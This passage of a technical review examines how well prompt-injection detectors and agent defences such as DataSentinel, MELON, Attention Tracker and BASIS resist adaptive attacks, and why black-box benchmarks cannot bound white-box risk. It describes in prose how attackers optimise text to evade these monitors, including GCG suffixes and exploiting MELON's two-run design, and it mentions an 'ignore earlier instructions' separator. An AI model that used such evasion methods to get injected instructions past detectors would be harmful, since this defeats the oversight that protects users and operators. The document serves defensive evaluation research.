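Other detectors build the secret into the test itself. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses known-answer detection with a random seven-character key as the hidden answer. It flags any text that stops the detecting model from repeating the key. Fine-tuning makes this model unusually easy to divert. The training alternates between optimising injections to evade the model and retraining it to catch them.

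Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights of both the detecting model and the protected model, along with the template of the detection instruction, but not the key. There are about 8 billion possible keys of seven capital letters, so the attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key if the operator generated it. If the operator copied the default key from the published experiments, the attacker could look it up.

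But an attacker doesn't have to know the key. They can look for a text that leaves the detecting model able to repeat any key while still diverting the protected model. Liu and colleagues tested this attack by optimising texts against random stand-in keys k′:

minimise (average over k′ of the loss for repeating k′) + γ · (payload loss)

Here γ balances the two goals. The detector missed at most 6% of these attacks for every application task except sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). When the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, it missed 87%. The attacker then only has to change the answer, not the task, so the text may contain no instruction that would stop the detecting model from repeating the key. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reports a structural weakness in known-answer detection in general,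 which a handwritten attack can exploit without white-box access.

Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel using two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The application asked the protected model to do one, and the attacker added text before the data to make it do the other. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write this text, rewarding it for higher scores. The attack bypassed the detector every time. In both directions, the protected model reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about as high as with no defence. In their example, the text redefines the task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

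Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the method section of the DataSentinel paper but report no comparison without it, so their experiment doesn't show how much the attacker gained from knowing the design. The attacking model also received a score that depended partly on how likely the detecting model was to output the real key. An outsider attacking a live system would not normally get feedback based on the secret key, but an attacker with the detecting model's weights could compute a similar score from stand-in keys.

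Liu and colleagues had access to gradients and still did much worse against DataSentinel when the two tasks differed. They ran only 50 optimisation steps, so the gap may be due more to their method and effort than to their level of access.

### How much knowing MELON's design helped

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, look for injections in an agent's actions instead of in the text it reads. They start from the observation that once an injection has taken over an agent, the agent's next action depends very little on what the user asked for. MELON therefore runs the agent twice at each step:

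1. The normal run uses the user's request and everything the agent has retrieved so far.
2. The second run uses the same retrieved material, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally requires no tools.
3. MELON stores the tool calls from the second run, such as a call to send an email, and compares them with those from the normal run. If any two are similar enough, it reports an attack.

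Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's meetings, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. If the agent tries to send that email both in the normal run and in a second run without the user's request, the request can't be the reason. MELON also keeps the second run's tool calls from earlier steps, because in the normal run the agent may finish the user's task before it turns to the attacker's.

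For MELON, Zhu and colleagues assume that attackers control the retrieved material but can't see the model's inputs or outputs inside the agent. Nasr and colleagues add that MELON implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the substitute task. If a text causes the malicious call only when the agent is working on the user's real request, the second run, which uses the substitute task, produces no matching call. MELON's two-run design is public and the same in every deployment, whereas an operator can replace DataSentinel's key at any time.

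Nasr and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. A language model repeatedly rewrote each injection, guided by the agent's responses and a score from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the malicious task, so these figures are end-to-end success rates. All of them are for agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta:

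| Attack | Defence | What the attacker knew about MELON | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | MELON | Nothing | 23% |
| Search with feedback | MELON | Nothing explicit | 76% |
| Search with feedback | MELON | Paper and implementation | 95% |
| Search with feedback | None | Not applicable | 100% |

The share of failed attacks against MELON fell from 24% to 5% when the search used knowledge of its design. Both searches used the same agent model and general method, so the 19-point difference is a reasonable estimate of what that knowledge adds for an attacker who already gets feedback. The search without it found by chance some texts that caused the malicious call only in the normal run, while the informed search quickly found a way to make the agent behave differently in the two runs.

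Feedback seems to have made up for much of the missing knowledge, since the uninformed search did far better than the fixed template. Entrants in a public competition run by Nasr and colleagues also produced 69 successful attacks on MELON without knowing which defences were in place. An attacker who plants text on a web page and never learns what happened can't search this way. Knowing the design could help such an attacker by much more than 19 points, or much less, but the experiment didn't test this case.

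The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the paper from that of the implementation, because the informed attacker had both. I suspect the paper matters more, since the successful strategy follows from the two-run design it describes. The difference doesn't measure the value of white-box access either, because neither search used gradients or the model's internal states.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. If both figures come from the same 80 scenarios, the difference is about 15 scenarios, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 8 to 30 points. Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per scenario, and they say results vary considerably between runs. They report a figure for the uninformed attacker only on Llama-3.3-70B. The other three models they tested with MELON have one search result each, from 71% to 89%, so it isn't clear how much knowing the design would help against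 a different agent.

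## What white-box tests of injection detectors have measured

Neither of the searches against MELON used gradients. Three studies that did use gradients against injection detectors give enough detail to compare. Their targets were Attention Tracker, BASIS (a newer detector that also relies on attention), and a probe on one layer of the open model Qwen3-4B. All three check a language model's internals for signs that an injected instruction is diverting it. An operator can rely on such a detector only if the signs appear whenever the model obeys an injection, so the attacker tries to make the model obey one without producing those signs.

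### Attention Tracker

Attention Tracker does very well in some static tests. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured an AUC of 1.000 for it on each of six language models. Jia and colleagues built an adaptive attack against it because, they note, its developers had never tested it against one.

Each of their test cases pairs a task set by the application with a different task chosen by the attacker. In OpenPromptInjection, both come from a set of seven text tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. In MMLU-PI, which Jia and colleagues made from a collection of exam questions, both are multiple-choice questions. The attacker's task follows the application's data, after a separator meant to make the model switch tasks. In the static test, the separator was a handwritten claim that the first task was finished, plus an order to ignore earlier instructions.

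Attention Tracker caught all 4,900 static injections in OpenPromptInjection but missed 69% of those in MMLU-PI. It flagged none of the 700 harmless texts in the first benchmark or the 200 in the second.

For the adaptive attack, Jia and colleagues used GCG to minimise the joint objective described earlier, with Attention Tracker's focus score as the evasion term. The same small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, supplied the attention patterns and carried out the tasks, so a single set of weights gave the attacker gradients for both terms. They tried three versions of the attack, each of which let GCG change more of the text:

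| What GCG could change | Evasion rate, OpenPromptInjection | Evasion rate, MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (static attack, full benchmark) | 0% | 69% |
| Separator | 66% | 100% |
| Separator and the attacker's instruction | 96% | 100% |
| Separator, instruction and the attacker's data | 96% | 100% |

The separator attack is the most informative because Jia and colleagues also checked whether the model followed the injection. Every text that evaded the detector made the model give the attacker's answer, so the end-to-end success rate was 66% on OpenPromptInjection and 100% on MMLU-PI. In these cases, the model carried out the injected task, but its attention did not shift enough to cross the detector's threshold.

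The 96% figure is harder to interpret because Jia and colleagues don't report how often those payloads worked. GCG had replaced words in the instruction itself, so some payloads may have evaded the detector because they were no longer working injections. The 66% figure is therefore the better one for estimating the risk to an application.

The adaptive figures come from small samples because optimising each text takes a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues attacked 50 cases from OpenPromptInjection and 25 from MMLU-PI, using a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The 66% is 33 cases out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 78%, which is still far from zero. On MMLU-PI the detector was already missing most injections, but chance is unlikely to explain that result either. If each text had a 69% chance of evading detection, all 25 would do so about once in 10,000 tries.

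The experiment does not show how much of the rise came from targeting the detector. GCG replaced the handwritten separator, which openly tells the model to ignore its instructions, with something quite different. An optimised separator might have drawn less attention even without an evasion term in the objective. Jia and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models using GCG both with and without adapting it to the defence, but for Attention Tracker they report only the adapted version.

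They also report evasion at only one threshold. On MMLU-PI, where the static AUC was 1.00, a better threshold would have caught nearly all the static injections with few false alarms. They report no AUC for the optimised texts, so it is unclear whether these texts scored just like harmless ones, in which case no threshold would help, or evaded detection only because the threshold was badly chosen.

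### A probe on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B

The probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* came out of an attempt to find where in a model the decision to obey an injection takes effect. The researchers set up Qwen3-4B as a company's customer service assistant and sent it messages that tried to make it abandon that role. They then reran the cases in which it had obeyed, replacing its internal state at one layer at a time with the average state from cases in which it had resisted.

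Overwriting any of the first 18 of the 36 layers changed little. Overwriting layer 24 made the model resist about 90% of the time, and random noise of the same size had a much smaller effect. The researchers predicted that layer 24 would also be the best place for a detector. They argue that an early layer mostly reflects the wording of a message, while layer 24 reflects the decision to comply, however the attacker spells the instruction.

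Their static tests fit this prediction. They trained a linear classifier on the internal state at each of several layers and tested each one against 100 harmless queries full of words common in attacks. The classifier at layer 24 had an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, the layer 1 classifier caught only 13.3% of the injections, while the layer 24 classifier caught all of them. The layer 24 classifier also caught every injection disguised in four other ways, including synonyms and invisible characters.

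The classifier did much worse against an attacker who had its weights. The attack used one GCG suffix, optimised for use on many prompts, to lower the layer 24 score while keeping the model obedient. The share of injections caught fell from 100% to 48% at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless texts. The classifier's resistance to five kinds of disguise therefore did not show that it would resist a suffix built to mislead it.

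The researchers write that the model stayed compliant, but they don't give a compliance rate. The rate matters because GCG suffixes can interfere with the payload in this setup. In a separate experiment, the researchers optimised a 20-token suffix on 20 attack prompts and added it to 280 others. The share of those 280 that the model obeyed fell from 28% to 10%.

If the model still complied when the evading suffix was present, the result also weakens the researchers' account of what the probe detects. A probe that measured the decision to comply would fire whenever the model complied, whatever the suffix said. The probe more likely measures something that usually accompanies the decision. The full state at layer 24 may still carry the decision, but a linear classifier uses only one direction in that state, so the attacker only has to move the state along that direction to evade the probe.

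The sample size is also missing. All the recall figures in this test are multiples of 1/40, which would fit a sample of 40 prompts. If there were 40 prompts and the detector caught 19, the 95% confidence interval for recall is roughly 33% to 63%. The researchers describe the detector as a lightweight complementary signal and don't recommend using it alone.

### BASIS

Qin and colleagues argue that many models ignore most injections if the application's prompt is well written. An ordinary detector that blocks every injection then stops the application from doing its real task, even when the model would have done it correctly. With one fairly robust prompt, Qwen3-8B resisted 450 of 500 static injections, and Attention Tracker and Prompt Guard would both have blocked all 450.

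BASIS therefore tries to predict whether the model will obey. Just before the model starts its reply, BASIS looks at each attention head, a component that distributes attention over the input. For each head it computes

ρ = attention on the instruction / (attention on the instruction + attention on the data)

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the application's instruction, 10% to the data and the rest to formatting marks, its ratio is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If an injection in the data then shifts 20 percentage points of attention from the instruction to the data, the ratio falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25.

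Two linear probes use these ratios. The existence probe estimates whether the data contains an injection, and the breach probe estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects a text only if both estimates exceed their thresholds. In the static tests, it rejected none of the harmless texts.

BASIS lets many injections through on purpose, so the report's usual measure is misleading here. Qin and colleagues measure breach recall, the share of working injections that BASIS rejects, and the attack success rate after defence, which is end-to-end success: the share of all attempts that pass BASIS and also work. The payload is an instruction to output an exact phrase, and the model's compliance is checked with fixed rules.

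For the adaptive tests, Qin and colleagues gave the attacker access to the probes and used two search methods. One was GCG. The other, AutoDAN, evolves natural-sounding text by a genetic algorithm, keeping the candidates that score best. The attacker aimed each method at one probe at a time while also trying to make the payload work:

| Attack | Attempts | Worked on the undefended model | Rejected by BASIS | Passed and worked | Success after defence |
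|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mixture | 500 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 0.6% |
| GCG against the breach probe | 50 | 45 | 33 | 12 | 24.0% |
| AutoDAN against the breach probe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GCG against the existence probe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| AutoDAN against the existence probe | 50 | 49 | 49 | 0 | 0% |

(The fourth column counts only injections that would have worked.)

Of the four optimised attacks, only GCG against the breach probe got anything through. Breach recall fell from 94.0% to 73.3%, and success after defence rose from 0.6% to 24.0%. That fortyfold rise overstates how badly the detector did, because the attack also made the payload much more effective. Success after defence is the product of two rates:

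| | Attempts that work on the undefended model | Working attempts that BASIS misses | Success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static mixture | 10% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| GCG against the breach probe | 90% | 26.7% | 24.0% |

The attack success rate rose ninefold and the miss rate about 4.4-fold. The success rate also depends on how often the attacks work on the undefended model. If the optimised attacks had worked there only 10% of the time, the higher miss rate would have produced a success rate of 2.7% instead of 24.0%. The 24.0% matters to an operator because a real attacker can improve the payload too, but the miss rate is the better measure of how much the probes weakened. With 12 misses in 45, its 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 41%.

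The ordinary evasion rate, which counts every injection the detector passes whether or not it works on the model, would have made BASIS look better under GCG than in the static test. In the static test, BASIS passed 82% of injections, including 3 that worked and about 409 that the model resisted. Under GCG it passed 30%, including 12 that worked and 3 that the model resisted. The rate fell even though four times as many working injections got through, from a tenth as many attempts.

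BASIS rejects a text only when both probes fire, so an attacker only has to keep one from firing. The existence probe fired on all 99 working attacks aimed at it. An operator who blocked on that probe alone would have stopped them all, but would also have blocked the 450 static injections that the model resisted anyway. The 12 successful attacks targeted the breach probe and presumably passed because it scored them as harmless. If so, the attacker exploited the requirement that both probes fire, which also spares users needless refusals.

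AutoDAN's failure doesn't show how much gradients matter, because AutoDAN also had to keep its text fluent. A result of 0 in 50 is also consistent with an evasion rate of up to about 7%. Qin and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on one model, one task (judging sentiment) and one prompt. The model resisted all 500 static injections with their two most heavily defended prompts, but they didn't try optimised attacks on those prompts.

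### Comparing the results

The table gives the share of injections each detector missed. For BASIS it counts only injections that worked on the undefended model.

| Detector and attack | Attacked texts | False positive rate | Missed, static | Missed, white-box | Did the payload still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, OpenPromptInjection, separator only | 50 | 0% | 0% | 66% | Yes, in every text that evaded detection |
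| Attention Tracker, OpenPromptInjection, separator and instruction | 50 | 0% | 0% | 96% | Not reported |
| Attention Tracker, MMLU-PI, separator only | 25 | 0% | 69% | 100% | Yes, in every text that evaded detection |
| Layer 24 probe, one suffix for many prompts | Not stated | 5% | 0% | 52% | Reported as yes, without a rate |
| BASIS, GCG against the breach probe | 50 | 0% | 6% | 27% | Yes, by definition; 24% of all attempts succeeded |
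| BASIS, the other three attacks | 50 each | 0% | 6% | 0% | None passed |

These figures aren't comparable enough to rank the detectors. Jia and colleagues optimised against individual cases, while the attack on the layer 24 probe needed a single suffix to work across many prompts, which is harder. An attacker who tailored a suffix to each prompt might have evaded that probe more often. The models, tasks and payloads also differ.

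Studies of related detectors have had similar results. *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Jahed and Alouani, 2026) found that a single optimised suffix could get most injections past detectors that track drift in a model's activations, although on one of the two models tested it often disrupted the reply. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that JBShield, a jailbreak detector that reads a model's activations, was much weaker against an attack designed for it than its original tests had suggested. Some white-box attacks have failed, including three of the four against BASIS and one, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, against a harm probe on a state-space model (an alternative to the transformer).

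### The gap in coverage: text classifiers

All the detectors attacked in these tests read a language model's internals. The three main studies also include text classifiers, which process only the text, for comparison.

Jia and colleagues ran Meta's 2024 Prompt Guard only in the static test. It missed no injections on either benchmark, but only because it flagged almost everything. Its AUC was 0.92 and its false positive rate 89% on OpenPromptInjection, compared with 0.75 and 84% on MMLU-PI. The team chose Attention Tracker for the adaptive attack because it had performed well. Attacking Prompt Guard would have been useful only at a different threshold, since few operators would accept one that blocks nearly nine in ten harmless texts.

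In the layer 24 study, Protect AI's text classifier faced only the suffix built for the probe. Its recall fell from 62.5% to 60.0%, which would be a single prompt in a sample of 40. Even without the suffix, it missed more than a third of the injections. The result does not show how the classifier would perform against a suffix optimised with its own gradients. Qin and colleagues likewise tested Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier only on static attacks, where their average AUCs were 0.921 and 0.950.

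None of these studies ran a gradient attack on Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard. Such an attack on BASIS or the layer 24 probe requires the weights of the protected model, since the detector's signal comes from that model. Attacking a separate text classifier requires only the classifier's weights, which can be downloaded for Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard. An open classifier is therefore exposed to this kind of attack even when the model it protects is a closed commercial one, while the tests above mostly cover attackers who also have the language model's weights.

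The measured rates can't be assumed to apply to text classifiers, and some of the differences favour an attacker targeting a classifier. A detector that reads the protected model's internals relies on the same computation through which the payload affects the model, so a change that hides the injection may also stop the model from following it. A separate classifier doesn't share that computation. DeBERTa encoders also read text in both directions, so words added at the end can change how the encoder represents everything before them, which can't happen in a language model that reads from left to right.

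Other differences favour the defender. The attacker's text has to work against both the detector and the model it protects, and the two may split it into different tokens, as Zhan and colleagues found when they optimised attacks against a DeBERTa detector. If the protected model is closed, the attacker also has no gradients for optimising the payload.

The closest related evidence gives little reason to expect text classifiers to be more robust. Gao's gradient attack changed an open safety classifier's verdict on 21 of 30 harmful replies, and Biswas got most injections past Prompt Guard 2 using only its scores. But the classifier Gao attacked detects harmful replies, not injections, and Biswas's paraphrased injections often stopped working as attacks. Running a gradient attack on Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard and checking whether the injections still work would measure the risk directly.

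## Why black-box benchmarks set no upper limit on white-box risk

Without results from a gradient attack on Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard, someone choosing between such classifiers has to rely mostly on black-box tests. These tests can't be used to estimate a detector's white-box risk, even with a safety margin added, because a low black-box evasion rate is compatible with any white-box evasion rate, up to 100%.

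### What two benchmarks hold fixed

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench from about 40,000 labelled prompts, with six types of injection that include explicit overrides, role-play and encoded instructions. They kept the attacker simple and gave it no feedback. An attack succeeds if the detector labels it clean. They also published a checksum for each data file, so anyone can confirm that the test set hasn't changed.

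*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker in a similar way but tests how much jailbreaks increase a system's unsafe responses. It records how often the system responds unsafely to 264 direct requests for harmful content, then repeats the test with the requests rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The attacker sends one prompt, sees one response, and has no access to the weights, the system prompt or the workings of any safety classifier. Across eight models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

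| | PIDS-Bench | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | A detector alone | A whole system |
| Attacks | Fixed texts of six injection types | Known jailbreak techniques applied to 264 requests |
| Feedback the attacker can use | None | None, since each attempt is a single prompt |
| What counts as success | The detector labels the text clean | The system gives an unsafe response |

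The MLCommons figures can't be converted into evasion rates for a detector. If a system includes a safety classifier, the system's score combines the classifier's performance with the model's own refusals. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked. Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by the automated judge, and models that refuse anything resembling a jailbreak.

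All eight models have public weights, so an attacker could download any of them and compute gradients. The benchmark leaves that attacker out.

### What PIDS-Bench found

PIDS-Bench is more informative about false alarms than about attacks. Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa classifier that had an F1 score of 0.988 on their main test. F1 combines the share of injections caught with the share of flagged texts that are injections. The classifier also flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that they chose from public collections for touching on security, instructions or similar topics, and 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

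Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each of the three detectors they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless public prompts. With F1 at that level, the DeBERTa classifier flagged at least 22.6% of them, averaged over five training runs. In the run they examined closely, about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, and most of the rest scored below 0.1. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the first group would also let many injections through.

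Retraining helped only with prompts that resembled the training data. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless lookalikes to that data, the false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts. It fell only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts, so a developer who tested only on the specially written ones would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

The benchmark also tested detectors on unfamiliar subjects and formats. DistilBERT, a smaller classifier, caught nearly all the injections phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. Wrapping harmless prompts in JSON, padding them with other text, or adding an official-looking prefix raised the DeBERTa classifier's false positive rate to 81%, although these prompts already came from the difficult harmless set.

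Among the detectors that anyone can download, Protect AI's classifier caught 85.8% of the injections in the main test, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 36.9%. Prompt Guard 2's score is lower partly because Meta and the benchmark define injection differently. Only 29% of the injections in the benchmark's pool are explicit overrides, the kind Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to catch.

In the part of the benchmark that concerns evasion, the DeBERTa classifier caught 98.7% of 405 injections disguised with swapped letters, lookalike characters or invisible characters. But its training data contained the same kinds of disguise, and Shire and Kim say the result measures sensitivity to known changes, not robustness to new ones.

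### Reasons to test from outside

Black-box tests let anyone with an account send the same texts to a closed product and an open classifier and compare the labels. White-box tests couldn't replace them, because only the vendor can run a gradient attack on the closed product.

Black-box tests also take much less compute. A static test runs the detector once on each text, and the main test in PIDS-Bench contains 2,070 injections. At the standard GCG budget of 256,000 queries per suffix, attacking each injection separately would take about 530 million runs per detector. Jia and colleagues attacked only 75 cases in their adaptive test of Attention Tracker.

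Many real attackers don't have access to the weights. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) defend a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. They assume an attacker who can use the public interface and plant text in places such as product reviews and support tickets, but can't see the weights or the system prompt. They argue that this assumption fits a public chatbot, and that defining the attacker narrowly makes results easier to reproduce and compare. They exclude gradient-based suffixes because these require white-box access.

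Assuming that attackers cannot see a detector's weights is reasonable when those weights never leave the operator's servers, but less convincing when anyone can download the classifier. A fixed test can understate the risk even from the attacker Ahmed and colleagues describe, who can make unlimited automated queries. They measured their defence on a dataset of 5,080 harmless and adversarial samples, where it cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%. An attacker who kept probing the defended system and adjusting each text might do considerably better than 11.3%.

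A white-box attack would also reveal nothing about most of Shire and Kim's findings, because their main results concern harmless texts, which attackers usually don't write. Operators need those results because, if one text in a thousand were an injection, only 7% of the texts the DeBERTa classifier flagged would be real injections.

### The benchmark rate as a lower limit

An attacker who has a detector's weights can also use any black-box attack. They can submit texts to their own copy of the detector and look only at the labels or scores, or they can copy attacks from a benchmark. Because they can also use attacks that require the weights, their best attack is at least as effective as the best black-box attack.

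Let W be the highest evasion rate that any white-box strategy can achieve against a detector, B the highest that any black-box strategy can achieve, and b the rate that a black-box benchmark measured. Then

W ≥ B ≥ b

Both inequalities give only lower bounds. If b is 5%, then W is at least 5%, and the benchmark does not rule out a W of 100%.

A hypothetical example shows that the gap can be as wide as this allows. Suppose two detectors give the same label to every text in a benchmark, but one of them labels any text clean if it contains a certain sequence of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences. No benchmark would include the right one by chance, and an attacker who sees only labels would almost certainly never find it. An attacker with the weights might be able to find it by following gradients, and could then evade the flawed detector every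 time. W is therefore 100% for the flawed detector and could be low for the other, even though their benchmark scores are the same.

Real detectors have shown smaller gaps of this kind. The probe on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B caught every injection in five kinds of disguise, but missed about half once researchers optimised a suffix against it.

For the same reason, a benchmark can't reliably rank detectors by white-box risk. A detector that misses 2% of a benchmark's injections may have a higher white-box risk than one that misses 10%.

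The gap between W and B depends on attackers having limited budgets. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so a black-box attacker with unlimited queries could try them all and find the same best text as a white-box attacker. The weights help an attacker by shortening the search and by allowing trials on a private copy, which raise no alerts.

The ordering holds only if the two attackers are otherwise on equal terms:

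- **They may write the same texts.** If a benchmark lets the attacker compose a whole prompt, while the white-box attacker may only add 20 tokens to a fixed document, the white-box attacker can do worse. The payloads have to be the same too.
- **They have the same access to the protected model.** This matters for end-to-end success. An attacker who has the detector's weights but can't try anything on the protected model may do worse than a black-box attacker who can test payloads on the live system.
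- **The white-box attacker has enough computing power.** They need to run their own copy as often as the black-box attacker queries the real one. That is cheap for a small classifier but could be expensive for a detector built on a large language model.

The local copy also has to match the deployed detector, including any fine-tuning by the operator.

The benchmark's miss rate also has sampling error. If a detector misses 5 of 100 injections, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on similar injections runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the safer lower limit is 1.6%. If the benchmark counts only evasion, as PIDS-Bench does, the limit applies only to evasion, because some of the injections that get past the detector may not work.

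### What a perfect score shows

Statistics does provide an upper limit of a kind. Suppose a detector misses none of n injections. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a detector catches all 1,000 injections in a test, its developer could fairly claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 0.3% of injections drawn at random from the same source.

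But attackers look for texts that pass rather than drawing them at random. If the true miss rate were 0.3%, even an attacker who used only that same source would have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss by testing another 1,000 texts on a copy of the detector. The limit doesn't apply to attackers who write new kinds of text.

The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent, and benchmark texts often aren't. In the main test of PIDS-Bench, 801 of the 2,070 injections are paraphrases that a language model made from other examples. If 1,000 injections were ten versions each of 100 originals, and the detector always treated all ten versions of an original alike, the effective sample would be 100 and the upper limit would rise to about 3%. Maple and colleagues have a similar problem, since their attacks repeatedly transform only 24 requests in each hazard category. They give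 this as one reason for not publishing each system's results by category.

Results can change a great deal when the texts come from another source, even if nobody adapts them to the system being tested. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the attacker's goal. In many injection tests, the attacker tries to make a model drop its task and do something unrelated, such as print a fixed phrase. Gong and colleagues also wrote injections meant to produce a response close to the correct one. For example, if the user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m., the injected instruction is to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11.

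The attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, were all fixed in advance, with three attempts allowed per task. They were made without using the model's weights or searching for its weak points. Attacks with conventional goals succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks. The success rate rose to 36.7% when the attacks aimed for an incorrect answer that resembled the right one, and to 18.4% when they aimed for a harmful one.

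Gong and colleagues tested language models rather than detectors, but the statistical problem is the same. A larger sample of the conventional attacks would have made the 3.2% figure more precise but would not have revealed the 36.7% figure. The models' ranking also changed with the attacker's goal, so even a comparison between systems may hold only for one type of attack.

An upper limit that covered every text an attacker may write would need a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, in place of a sample.

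### What a search using only scores found

Nasr and colleagues measured how far a black-box attacker can get by adapting to a detector. The twelve defences they tested include prompts that remind a model of its task, models trained to resist attacks, separate detectors, and defences that rely on a secret. They attacked each defence with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, or a competition with more than 500 human participants, choosing whichever seemed most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm they hadn't merely fooled the automatic scoring.

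Four of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard, and Model Armor, a closed product from Google. Nasr and colleagues attacked them with the same kind of search they used on MELON, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The search received the detector's label and confidence score each time, and a genetic algorithm kept the most promising rewrites for the next round. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

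The search used no gradients, only information available through an interface that returns scores, although three of the four detectors have public weights. In the notation above, these rates are lower bounds on B, because a better search might have found more successful attacks, and W must be at least as high as B. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

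Even the black-box risk was therefore far higher than static scores would suggest. Protect AI's classifier missed 14% of the injections in Shire and Kim's main test, but the search got past it more than 90% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the texts were different and a static test gives each injection only one try, while a search can fail many times and still count as a success if it finds one text that works. That is fair if the attacker can also make many attempts, but it doesn't describe one who plants a single text and never learns what happened.

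Nasr and colleagues provide a closer comparison for two defences that aren't detectors. One marks the trusted parts of the input, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. Meta SecAlign is the training method behind the model that Gong and colleagues tested. Its developers had reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

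Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained no obvious attempt to override instructions. Some presented the malicious action as a routine step in a company procedure. A detector would have to flag a lot of ordinary business writing to catch them, and Shire and Kim found that false alarms are already a problem for these classifiers.

PIGuard did best of the four, which is some evidence that it is harder to attack by search. But 71% is again a lower limit, and PIGuard might not do best against an attacker who used gradients.

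### The cost of evasion

Getting past a detector can make an attack less effective. In the experiment described earlier, Biswas got most injections past Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's classifier by keeping the lowest-scoring of four paraphrases. But the share of injections that worked on the protected model fell from 38.5% to 15.4% for the paraphrases chosen against Prompt Guard 2 and to 19.8% for those chosen against Protect AI's classifier.

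This weakness seems to follow from what these detectors react to. Biswas scored harmlessly worded instructions both alone and inside a document. The average score from Protect AI's classifier fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when the instruction was inside a document, where an indirect injection would be. The added length did not cause the drop, since the instructions averaged 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. Prompt Guard 2 scored harmlessly worded instructions near zero in every setting and responded mainly to harmful content.

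An attacker can therefore lower the detector's score by making the instruction read like ordinary prose. But the protected model also relies on the wording to recognise an instruction. If the wording is too mild, the model may treat the instruction as just another sentence in the document. Biswas describes this as a small, accidental protection, since the detectors aren't recognising the injection itself.

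The size of the cost varied with the payload. Biswas used 13 injections of each of seven types, and the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Payload | Originals that worked | Rewrites that passed Protect AI's classifier and worked | Rewrites that passed Prompt Guard 2 and worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with emoji | 13 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Insert a scam | 8 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
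| Encode the output | 5 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Translate the output | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Misinformation, reversed text or ciphers | 5 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
| All | 35 of 91 | 15 of 91 | 14 of 91 |

Biswas concludes that rewriting is most effective for the most dangerous type of attack, the emoji payload. The counts support this only for Protect AI's classifier, since more scams than emoji payloads got past Prompt Guard 2 and still worked. The emoji payload is also dangerous only in that it works reliably, and a scam that works less often could do far more harm. With 13 injections per type, the differences between types are uncertain.

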